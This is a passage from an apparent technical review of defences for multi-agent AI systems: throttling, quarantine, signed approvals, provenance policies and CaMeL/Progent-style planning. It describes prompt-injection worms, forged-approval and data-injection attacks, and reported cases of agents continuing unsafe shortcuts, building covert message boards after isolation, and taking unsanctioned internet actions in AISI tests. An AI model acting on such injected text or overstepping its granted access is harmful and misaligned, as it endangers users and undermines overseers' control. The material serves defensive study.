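It is an open question whether agents behave regularly enough for this to work. An agent that reconciles two ledgers each night probably contacts the same few services every time, so even one new contact is suspicious, but an agent assigned to find suppliers is supposed to contact services it has not used before. Email may be the closer parallel. Williamson later designed an email throttle on the same principle, because a virus sends messages much faster than a person does and to different addresses.

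### How a compromise spreads

A simple model from the study of epidemics shows what such limits have to achieve. Let k be the number of new agents that a compromised agent contacts, and p the chance that each contact succeeds. On average, each compromised agent then compromises

R = k × p others.

If a compromised agent has eight contacts and a 30% chance of compromising each, R = 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. One compromised agent then leads to an average of about 2.4 new compromises in the first round, 5.8 in the second, 14 in the third and 80 in the fifth. With three contacts, R = 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so each round is smaller on average than the last and the outbreak dies out. It may still do damage first, because the expected total, counting the first agent, is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 compromised agents.

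Improving the model's resistance lowers p, and throttling lowers k. With eight contacts, halving p from 0.3 to 0.15 reduces R to 1.2, so the compromise still spreads. But k counts all the contacts an agent makes while it is compromised, so an agent limited to one new contact an hour still makes eight in eight hours. At that rate, with p = 0.3, the company has to find and clean the agent within about three hours and 20 minutes to keep R below 1. Throttling therefore gives people hours instead of seconds to respond, which might be enough if somebody is monitoring the agents.

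The pattern of connections also affects whether an infection persists. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites Kephart and White's finding that a computer virus persists only above a threshold set by how often machines make contact and how quickly they are cured. In a network where a few members have a huge number of links, that threshold falls towards zero. An orchestrator, or a tool that every agent calls, has that many links, so the tightest limits belong there.

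#### Self-spreading prompts

In 2024, two experiments showed that malicious instructions could spread between agents through text alone. Morris II planted a self-copying instruction in an email. When an AI email assistant retrieved that email to help write a reply, it leaked data and forwarded the instruction to the next assistant. Prompt Infection made the agents inside one system pass a malicious instruction to each other. Wu and colleagues describe another project, Agent Smith, that did something similar with an image placed in one agent's memory.

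Newer work tests software that people actually use. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a self-spreading message against unmodified copies of OpenClaw on a private network. They counted a trial as a success only if the message installed itself in the agent's settings, ran after a restart, and then appeared in the agent's reply to an ordinary request. In 2,250 trials with five models, the message succeeded 63% of the time, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5.

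They also followed chains of up to five agents. Chains averaged 4.8 steps when the infection travelled as a software package, but 3.0 when each agent had to repeat the message in its own output, because the models gradually made the wording less exact. This limits the spread without any added controls, but an attacker can avoid it by pointing agents to a fixed file. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a worm also used files to spread between different agent frameworks, a route that a limit on calls between agents would not cover.

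Zhang and colleagues then projected how an infection might spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents if each had five contacts per round. R would be 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for Minimax agents and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi agents. If operators cleaned 5% of infected agents each round, the share of Kimi agents infected would settle at about 95%. Cleaning half of the infected agents each round would still leave between 37% and 58% of agents infected, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more frequent cleaning cannot prevent a large outbreak by itself.

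Their formula can also be used to work out how strict a throttle would have to be. If operators clean half of the infected agents each round, the infection dies out when k × p is below 1. Two contacts per round would be few enough for Kimi agents (0.8) but too many for Minimax agents (1.68). If operators clean only 5%, k × p has to be below about 0.053, which allows a Kimi agent roughly one new contact every eight rounds. Few useful systems could work under that limit, so operators need both throttling and clean-up.

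The 40,000-agent outbreak is a calculation rather than an observed event, and it assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts and that laboratory success rates hold everywhere. OpenClaw's own sandbox was a more direct remedy and stopped the attack completely, but none of the real deployments that Zhang and colleagues observed had turned on the controls that would break the cycle.

Unsafe behaviour may spread without an attacker. Wu and colleagues at Tencent gave agents 20 tasks that they could complete properly or by a forbidden shortcut. On ordinary runs, the four models tested did prohibited harm 0–5% of the time. When the agents took over work in which the shortcut was already under way, they did so 40–95% of the time. These rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone asked for the harmful action directly.

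An agent that would rarely think of an unsafe shortcut itself may readily continue one already begun. However, the unsafe work came from a deliberately modified model, and the agents received it as their own earlier steps, which is probably more persuasive than a message from an unfamiliar agent. Wu and colleagues did not show unsafe behavior spreading from agent to agent unaided.

### Circuit breakers and quarantine

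A circuit breaker cuts off calls when something crosses a set level. After a pause, it usually lets a few through to test whether the problem has passed. The virus throttle's cut-off at 100 queued connections is one example, though it doesn't include these trial calls. Another is Auto-review's rule that three denials in a row end the turn. Breakers in ordinary software normally count errors, but a hijacked agent's calls mostly succeed, so a breaker for agents has to measure other things, such as refusals, new contacts or spending.

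After the breaker trips, someone has to decide how much to stop. The agent that triggered the alarm may already have passed bad data to others, but stopping everything discards good work. Zhan and colleagues built Airlock to stop only the agents that the bad data may have reached. It runs on top of EdgeCitadel, which records what every agent reads and writes. When an alert arrives, Airlock uses those records to trace where the faulty output went, pauses each agent that used it, and blocks those agents' pending actions. If it cannot determine which inputs an agent used, it assumes the agent used all of them.

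The test used a smart-home service. A planning agent supplied a schedule with a corrupted entry, and an assistant read the schedule while answering users and switching a lamp. A separate automation agent controlled two other devices. The table shows the average results when the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work.

| Response | Corrupted lamp commands | Corrupted answers to users | Commands from the unaffected agent |
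|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the faulty agent's future links | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the affected team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, smallest sufficient cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Dealing only with the source was too late, because the assistant had already stored the bad entry. Full quarantine did no better than stopping the team in this case. The last option withdrew only the permission to use the lamp, so the assistant stayed available but kept giving bad answers, because the researchers had chosen not to protect its answers. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, rejecting the schedule worked best, with all 45 answers correct, compared with nine under full quarantine.

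Airlock's advantage is clearer in the wider tests, where it blocked every faulty action after the alert on the main test systems. The controls built into A2A and LangGraph, a common agent framework, either contained no more than a third of the faults or preserved no more than 16% of the work without redoing it. Airlock's designers ran these comparisons themselves. They also take the alert as given and exclude agents that adapt to evade it.

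Quarantine also has to take effect quickly. The first preventable lamp command came 7.6 seconds after the alert, while the slowest 1% of control messages to the busiest computer took about 2.3 seconds or more. An agent making 20 calls a second could make 46 calls in 2.3 seconds. The token bucket above would limit it to 12, so a rate limit also reduces how many calls an agent can make before quarantine takes effect.

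Cleaning up one set of agents may not end the problem. Zhan and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents, supposedly isolated from one another during a security test in July 2026, used a shared software repository as a message board. Staff halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The industry group CoSAI (2026) recommends destroying each agent's environment when its task ends so that a compromised agent keeps no foothold. This gives an infection less time to spread, but it doesn't stop the next agent from finding the same route.

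### Attacks that stay within the limits

A single call may do the damage. The £600 subscription renewal uses only one token, as does an email containing a customer's medical records. A designer can make calls with larger consequences use more tokens, much as network engineers take one token per byte so that large packets use more. If a payment uses one token per pound and the bucket holds 1,000, a £50,000 payment can never go through. This works for harms that can be measured. A leaked password has no obvious token value, so permissions or judgement have to deal with it.

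An attacker can also stay below any rate limit by working slowly. A worm that tried one new machine a second would never have filled the virus throttle's queue, and a data thief can copy 50 records an hour for months. Longer-term budgets help, as do the expiry rules in the first view, because a slow attack needs long-lasting access. Slowing an attack offers no protection by itself if no one examines the logs.

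An attacker can get around a per-identity limit by creating new identities. Sparks and colleagues admit that, even with their fixes, an attacker with enough separate accounts could still produce a huge number of messages. A company can address this among its own agents by tying the budget to the task or the principal, so that a new agent brings no new tokens. An outsider who can register unlimited agents is harder to deal with.

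Rate limits also slow legitimate work. An agent that could otherwise read 500 pages in 25 seconds would need a little over eight minutes under the example bucket. That delay may be acceptable for a market report, but it is less so in CoSAI's scenario of a 2 a.m. outage, where an agent pulls logs, opens a chat channel and checks who is on call within seconds, before a human has noticed. A good emergency response and an attack both look like a sudden burst of calls to rarely used systems. A larger bucket would let that agent respond quickly, but it would also let an attacker who hijacked the agent act just as fast.

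## Do the controls hold once an agent has been taken over?

An attacker who hijacks an agent's model decides what it writes and which tools it requests, but the harness, the credentials and the services behind the tools may all still work as designed. The three views differ on what happens next.

If the first view is right, the agent will request harmful actions but complete only those its credentials allow. If the second is right, a judge will also stop some of the harmful actions that the credentials allow, unless the attacker's text misleads the judge too. If the third is right, harmful actions will stay within the network's limits, whatever the agent writes.

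Testing these predictions requires measuring both how often the agent requests a harmful action and how often that action takes place. Recording only requests can make a well-protected system look unsafe, while recording only completed actions can hide that its agents are thoroughly compromised.

### How well models resist by themselves

Controls outside the model matter more because attackers can often get in. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, including filters and models trained to resist attacks. They beat most of the defences over 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

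Models have improved, but in a public contest where 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, every model was still compromised at least once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lower rate is worrying for an agent that reads email from strangers all day. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts. This is only a rough guide, because attackers learn from failures and reuse what works, so real attempts are not independent.

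### A compromised reviewer with a check behind it

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) reports both measurements for a chain of four agents. A Supervisor starts each task, a Researcher gathers material, a Validator reviews the proposed action and an Executor carries it out. The Executor's tools worked on a database of 1,000 email records, so a harmful action changed real data. The team wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each three times with different random seeds.

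The Executor could make two checks before acting. It could verify a signed, single-use token that tied the approval to one task. It could also check whether the action was allowed under a separate policy that used nothing the agents had retrieved.

In the first attack, which represented poisoned shared memory, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that forged an approval without calling the model. In the second, the Researcher retrieved a document claiming that somebody had already reviewed and approved the action. The table gives averages over the three runs.

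| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Unsafe tasks that got past the Validator | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory | off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Poisoned memory | on | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | on | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Forged approval, with an added model | on | 0% | 4.2% | 7.4% |

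With poisoned memory, the Validator was equally useless whether the checks were on or off. Turning the checks on stopped every unsafe action and blocked no safe ones, as the first view predicts.

Safin and colleagues then tested each check separately against an attacker who also held the secret signing key. The token alone gave the same result as no protection, because the attacker could sign the forged approval, while the policy alone gave the same result as both checks together. A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the action, not that the action is allowed. It is therefore risky to rely entirely on an agent that both reviews actions and signs its own approvals. The token would presumably still stop an attacker without the key, but this test didn't cover that case. The comparison used a single seed, with 60 trials per condition.

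The 100% and 0% figures don't measure how easily an attacker could poison the memory, because the researchers built the compromise in. The main policy also copied the safe and unsafe labels used for scoring, so its perfect result shows only that the Executor followed the policy. To address this, the researchers wrote a second policy without using the labels, listing the permitted actions and the data each could access. Again no unsafe action ran, but the same group wrote the tasks and both policies.

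The handwritten policy considered only the action and the data involved, but it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. This shows another limit of the test, which had no pair of tasks where the same action on the same data was safe in one and harmful in the other. The invoice agent's £600 payment would make such a pair, because it would be fine for an approved invoice but not for a contract renewal that nobody had requested.

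The forged document led to no unsafe actions, even with the checks off, because the Validator found its claim of prior approval suspicious. But this suspicion also led the Validator to reject about half of the legitimate tasks. The checks can't explain the drop from 59.3% to 49.1%, since they can only stop actions that the Validator has already approved. Safin and colleagues attribute the drop to variation in the model's judgement.

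They then added an Observer, a separate call to the same model that removes claims of prior approval before the Validator reads the material. This use of a model's judgement made the system much more useful, reducing wrongly blocked tasks from 53 of 108 (49.1%) to 8 (7.4%). The Validator approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks, but the fixed policy stopped all three.

However, the planted claims were so blatant that the Observer, in a separate test, distinguished 60 clean retrievals from 60 tampered ones without an error. An attacker who knew about the Observer would write something subtler, and the work of Nasr and colleagues gives little reason to expect the Observer to perform as well against it. All of the results also come from one model, Gemma 4, in one framework.

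### What models request and what tools carry out

Newer models sometimes refuse the attacker's request themselves, but the differences between them are large. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, gave four models 48 tasks in which a message claimed approval for a protected action, such as paying an expense. When the accompanying proof of approval was invalid, the models still requested the action at these rates:

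| Model | Requested the action | Action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, since the tool checked every proof and rejected invalid ones. The middle column is more informative because it shows that a company relying on the model's caution could lose most of its protection by switching models, whereas the tool's check would work the same for all four. Work could also continue after a refusal. After 257 of the refusals, the researchers gave the model the correct record, and it chose a safe next step every time.

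Another test by Zhu and colleagues gives some reason for concern about the second view. Adding an authenticated identity and delegated authority to a false claim made Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron choose the protected action 33–42 percentage points more often. The increase was about the same for true claims, so the credentials made the models more likely to act but no better at spotting false claims. In a later test, identity alone had no consistent effect. A valid credential may make a judging model less cautious for a similar reason, although the study tested models that act rather than models that review.

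Asking a model to guard itself seems even weaker. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, but they still permitted most of these actions. A sandbox combined with a fixed policy outside the model stopped most attacks but also blocked some ordinary work.

An enforcement point isn't vulnerable to persuasive messages, but it can still have bugs. Jing reports that the first version of his system checked the description of an approved action but not the file that would run, so an attacker could get approval for one file and then swap in another. A later version let an attacker reuse an old approval. Jing found both bugs by running attacks, after design reviews had missed them.

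### How far a hijacked sub-agent can reach

Dantuluri and Sundi measured how much a compromised sub-agent could do with and without their broker, which checks a narrow token at every tool call. They generated 2,000 random delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, each pairing a tool with a resource. The sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions with an unrestricted credential, but an average of 1.5 with the broker.

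This contrast follows largely from how Dantuluri and Sundi set up the test. Each token covered exactly the sub-task the sub-agent had received, and the broker refused everything else, so 1.5 is the average size of the sub-tasks. The other figure is the size of the environment, so choosing an environment ten times as large would have made the reduction look ten times as large.

They acknowledge this and say the more important result is that the sub-agent's reach doesn't grow with the environment. This is valuable because a company could connect 50 new tools without exposing them to every existing sub-agent. But if a job needs 200 actions, a hijacked agent will have access to all of them.

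The test didn't involve a language model, and the broker isn't yet part of any of the agent frameworks Dantuluri and Sundi examined. They also point out that a real enforcement point would have to translate each tool call correctly into their simple pairs. This could be difficult for some tools, such as one that runs any command on a computer, which might count as one action even though it allows thousands.

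They also attacked the broker directly in 11 ways and sent it 200,000 forged tokens, and it accepted none of them. The large number of forgeries adds little evidence of security, because random changes aren't expected to produce a valid signature. One other attack succeeded. Each token works only with the receiving agent's workload identity, a credential that proves which program is making the request, but an attacker who could present the victim's identity could use a stolen token.

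Dantuluri and Sundi present this as an assumption rather than a flaw, which is fair if the attacker controls only the model's text. But someone who breaks into the harness or the computer it runs on may well get both credentials. Dantuluri and Sundi also have a commercial interest in the result, and they haven't released the test version of the broker for others to check.

### Blocking a route because of where it began

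A broker checks the authority of the agent making the call, so it may allow a trusted agent to act on a message that began with an untrusted one. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home where one agent searches the web and another controls the front-door lock.

The search agent, which the user installed from an outside source, has hidden instructions to ask for the door to be unlocked before every search. It has no access to the lock, but when the user asks it to search, it asks the other agents to unlock the door, and the lock agent does so. A hostile web page could make an honest search agent send the same message. Ji and colleagues call this privilege escalation, which they define as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request.

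The SEAGENT defence keeps a map of where information has travelled during a task, adding a link whenever a user, agent, tool or database passes information to another. Each agent and source of information is labelled trusted or unfiltered, and each tool has a low, moderate or high sensitivity. In the tests, a language model assigned the first labels and people then corrected them. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the information's route against a set of rules.

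One SEAGENT rule blocks any tool above low sensitivity if an unfiltered agent appears earlier on the route. In the example, information passes from the search agent to the lock agent to the unlocking tool. SEAGENT refuses the request because the search agent is not trusted, even though the lock agent is. OAuth token exchange, by contrast, doesn't let a service refuse a request because of an earlier actor. Another SEAGENT rule stops unfiltered outside content from leading to a sensitive action that writes or executes something. SEAGENT doesn't judge what the messages mean, so clever wording doesn't help an attacker.

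On AgentDojo, a common set of agent tasks with planted attacks, SEAGENT reduced the attacks' success rate from 39.1% to 0%. It also reached 0% on an extended version of the InjecAgent benchmark, where the rate for an unprotected agent ranged from 7% to 80% depending on the type of attack.

Ji and colleagues measured false alarms on a third set of tasks, API-Bank. They found none in tasks with one or two tools and two (5.1%) in tasks with three or more. In both cases, the agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would prevent these false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would also let planted instructions through.

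There is less evidence for groups of agents than the zeros suggest. The door-lock attack is a single case study, and Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for this kind of attack. When they tested whether groups of agents could still do useful work, they didn't label the tools or enforce the rules, so those results don't show how much legitimate cooperation the rules would block. The amount could be considerable. For example, if a company labels incoming email as unfiltered and payments as sensitive, the rule against outside content would stop an agent from paying a genuine invoice that arrived by email.

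### Misuse within the granted authority

Ji and colleagues also found an attack on CaMeL, which prevents planted text from adding steps to an agent's plan. A homeowner asks an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, and says her ID is in a recent message. The agent correctly plans to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker has added text to the message that gives their own ID, so the agent grants access to the attacker.

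The owner did ask the agent to grant access, the agent had permission to do so, and it took the right steps in the right order. The only error was the ID. Narrowing the agent's credential to "grant access to one person" would not have helped, because the attacker is one person. A sandbox would not have helped either, because sandboxing does not prevent misuse of tools and credentials that an agent needs for its work, according to an SC Media article sponsored by the security company Sophos.

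One partial remedy is to control where important values come from. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that checks every tool call against a policy before issuing a short-lived credential for it. The policy can require that a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, be supported by a trusted source, such as the user's request. An account number that appears only in an untrusted document would then fail the check.

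The table shows how often attacks succeeded on two benchmarks, with 949 attack cases in AgentDojo and 1,054 in InjecAgent.

| Benchmark and model | Without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% |

On tasks with no attack, the agents' completion rate was 3 to 12 percentage points lower with AgentCap than without it. Suresh and Gao ran each condition once. They fixed the policies before the tests but wrote them from the benchmarks' tool and task descriptions, so they knew which kinds of work to allow. The attacks came from the benchmarks and were not tailored to AgentCap, so the zeros are less certain than they look.

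The attacks that still worked against GPT-4o show the limits of such a system. In some, the attacker chose a value that the policy didn't protect. In others, the value arrived through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. The rest aimed only to make the agent write something false, which a check on tool calls can't detect. In a call chain, the next agent may receive that false statement as its instructions.

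A strict rule about trusted sources would reject the daughter's real ID along with the attacker's, because hers appears only in the message. The owner would have to supply the ID directly, or the agent would have to look it up in a trusted list of family members.

Another remedy is to require approval from several parties. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Llama on 80 tasks in which some approvers were compromised. When a rule required two approvals and the attacker controlled one approver, no false action went through. With two compromised approvers, every false action went through, because the proof was valid and the tool could not check the facts behind it. Llama was the only model to pass the trial run, partly because of how it behaved, so the result mainly confirms that the mechanism works as intended. In an earlier test, a rule requiring two of three approvers made Claude Sonnet 5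 so cautious that it took the action in only 0.8% of the cases where it was justified.

Extra approvers help only if the attacker has to compromise them separately. If three agents must approve an action but all read the same hostile email, that email might mislead all of them. An approver that checks the company's own records instead would be a much better safeguard.

Limits on quantity can reduce the damage when a malicious request passes every other check. In one small scenario, Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with credentials that had only an expiry time and a call budget. AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls and let the legitimate work finish, while the simpler credentials let eight calls through before the budget ran out. A smaller budget would have allowed fewer calls, but it would not stop the attacker at the front door, who needs only one.

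## Can the authority a task needs be stated in advance?

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a colleague's email. At first the agent needs permission only to find that email. The email asks the agent to post a summary of the user's recent messages to Slack, so it now also needs permission to read the inbox and post to Slack. Another message in the inbox contains planted text telling the agent to forward everything to a stranger. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to show why permissions are hard to set. The colleague's request and the attacker's both reach the agent as email text, and both require authority the user never mentioned.

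If the user had allowed only the search, the agent would have failed at the task, but allowing whatever a to-do list might plausibly require, including sending email, could have let the attack succeed. Silverlock's Agent Access Model would keep the original limit and make the user start a new task, whereas Google's Beyond Zero would expand and reduce access as the work changes. Which approach has smaller drawbacks depends largely on how many real tasks resemble this one.

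### Fixing the plan before reading anything

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a two-model defence that takes advance limits about as far as they can go. Its planning model writes a short Python program using only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. For the earlier request about job applicants, the program would fetch the records, get a summary from the second model and send it.

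An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before a tool call, it can check those origins against a policy, such as a ban on emailing private data to anyone not allowed to read it. The program therefore works as a statement of the task's authority. Untrusted data cannot add calls to the program, but it can affect which branch runs.

This design fails on the to-do email because the planning model would have to write steps for tasks it has never seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes it became clear that another step was needed only after a tool had returned its result. In other cases, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for similar ones, and the main program continued anyway.

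They tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that an orchestrator divides among four specialist agents. Across 112 tasks and five models, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Also keeping untrusted data separate at hand-offs lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

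Stronger models seem to anticipate more, which reduces the drawbacks of advance planning, but they also benefit less from it on current benchmarks. In security tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL cut successful attacks on GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. They warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than general resistance. A company that used CaMeL with GPT-5.5 would complete fewer tasks in exchange for protection against attacks outside the benchmark.

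Those tests left CaMeL's data policies off. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a separate run on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where turning the policies on halved CaMeL's completion rate to 37.5%. With the policies off, some attacks succeeded. The paper's rival system, Randori, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The result is encouraging, but the test had only 16 different tasks, and Randori's designers ran it.

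A fixed plan also leaves the data open to tampering, as in the earlier example of the attacker's ID in the daughter's message. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks which corrupted data without changing the plan succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL, even with its normal policies enabled.

Planning ahead is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents by having the planner write fallbacks for whatever might happen, such as a cookie notice appearing or a click failing. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan went unused on any given run. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without protection,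 the protected version completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts.

Those fallbacks also widen what the agent may do. Foerster and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls part of the screen can sometimes steer the agent into a planned branch that the user wouldn't have wanted in that situation. A plan with enough branches to handle surprises gives an attacker more branches to choose from, so writing the plan first doesn't entirely avoid the choice between granting too little authority and too much.

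A complete plan written in advance can be checked before anything happens. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes an extension that tests a CaMeL program against rules about order, such as requiring confirmation before a high-impact action. The extension treats any value whose origin it cannot establish as untrusted. An agent that chooses each step as it goes has no complete plan to check.

### Policies that a model writes

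Progent lets the limits change during a task but restricts how. Its policy is a list of permitted tool calls with conditions on their details, such as posting to Slack only when the recipient is the user. A model writes the initial policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. As results come in, the model can propose a new policy, and ordinary code compares the two. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

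A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that P′ allows nothing that P did not. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. In the to-do example, adding the inbox and Slack tools requires approval, and restricting Slack posts to the user's own account does not. If the planted text persuades the model to add a tool for forwarding email, that is another expansion, which the user can refuse.

Shi and colleagues tested several ways of handling these changes on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer:

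| Arrangement | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, never changed | 2.5% |
| Policy updates, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

Updating the policy improved security even when nobody refused an expansion, presumably because many updates removed permissions that the agent turned out not to need.

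Shi and colleagues did not count how often a policy was too wide or too narrow, but their results give some indication. The policy must have been too wide wherever an attack succeeded, and it could also have been too wide in runs where no attack used the excess. A policy that is too narrow should cause tasks to fail, but the completion rate stayed close to the rate without Progent. However, the AgentDojo tests always allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools, so the policy writer rarely had to predict what the agent would need to read.

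Tests on a second benchmark, ASB, had no such allowance. The attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with little effect on completed tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust.

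Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions. This is fairly good evidence that limits can be set in advance when the request is specific, as many of AgentDojo's are. The evidence is weaker for an instruction like "sort out the restocking", where the user hasn't yet decided what the work involves.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and because hostile tool results may lead the automatic updates to loosen the limits. The approval step addresses the second problem only if the approver notices it.

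### When the access was wider than the task

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed the results of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had deliberately broad access. It had run the exercise 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious attempts failed, but some actions had limited effects outside the test.

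AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what an attacker could do with the models, according to *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (Help Net Security, 2026). The agents therefore did not break out of anything. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this an authority failure, because the agents could do more than anyone intended.

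Accounts differ on what the agents' instructions ruled out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI identified the lack of specific instructions against using the open internet as one of the causes. But according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*, OpenAI said that in both actions its model used the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden. The instructions may have forbidden some uses and not others, but the network connection allowed the actions either way.

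A short list of approved sites would probably have prevented many of them. But AISI had left access open so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and listing those tools beforehand is hard to reconcile with that aim. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its later move to tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of each run, after which it could resume most of its evaluations.

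Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this is not an estimate for ordinary office agents, because the filters were off and AISI thought the near-impossible tasks might have led the agents to try more inventive methods. Still, the case shows that an agent may use authority its task doesn't need, even when no attacker has told it to.

### Approval fatigue

Progent's expansions, like Beyond Zero's challenges, depend on a person deciding carefully, which approval fatigue makes less likely as requests accumulate. Silverlock states that "an approval that is always granted is not a control." If one request in 1,000 is malicious, someone who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time and will finish sooner than a colleague who reads each request, but they may not learn about the malicious one until after the damage.

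The Windows prompts he cites don't measure how carefully people read the requests they still see, and neither does some OpenAI users' blanket approval of "python" commands.

Progent's results suggest how much a tired reviewer might matter. Automatically approving every expansion of the policy, much as a completely inattentive reviewer would, let 1.0% of attacks succeed, compared with none under human review. The gap is small because the initial policy had already blocked most attacks. It could be larger in a workplace, where attackers can design requests to look reasonable and reviewers have other work to do. Shi and colleagues separately tested mistaken approvals with an attack adapted to Progent, and report that Progent still blocked a substantial share.

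Two US officials disagreed over human oversight of AI agents at a conference in October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies had enough people to stay involved at every step, and preferred restricted privileges with continuous monitoring. He also said he would not give an agent his own privileges.

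Silverlock proposes asking people for approval less often. People would approve new or changed task templates, and would release particular high-risk actions that the template already covers. Each such approval would name a fixed resource, scope and lifetime. This should leave people more time for each decision, but a mistake in the template would do more harm because the agent would repeat it on every run.

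### Revising templates from logs

A company could correct its templates using records of what agents did. In Silverlock's proposal, the enforcement points keep the log, so the log doesn't rely on the model's account of its own behaviour. If a permission goes unused over many successful runs, the system proposes removing it. If agents keep failing because of the same refusal, and the request fits the task's definition and has the resource owner's support, the system proposes adding the permission. A person decides whether to accept each proposal, and any change applies only to later tasks.

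Removing unused permissions can break rare but important work. Suppose a nightly reconciliation job needs a recovery tool on one night in 200, independently of other nights. The chance that it won't need the tool in 100 nights is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so a reviewer with three months of logs could easily conclude that the tool is unnecessary. The reviewer would need nearly 600 nights of logs to have a 95% chance of seeing the tool used.

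An attacker can exploit the process of adding permissions. Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. The enforcement point will record each refusal accurately, but the record doesn't show whether the agent attempted the action for its task or because of planted text. If the planted text also makes the task fail, the refusals and failures will appear together, just as they would if the task really needed the action. The resource owner's independent judgement is therefore the main protection.

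Silverlock also suggests using the log to set more precise limits when a company first puts an agent behind these controls. This is sensible if no attacker is influencing the agent during the early runs. Otherwise, the company may mistake harmful actions for part of the job and write them into the template.

### An agent that serves Alice and Bob

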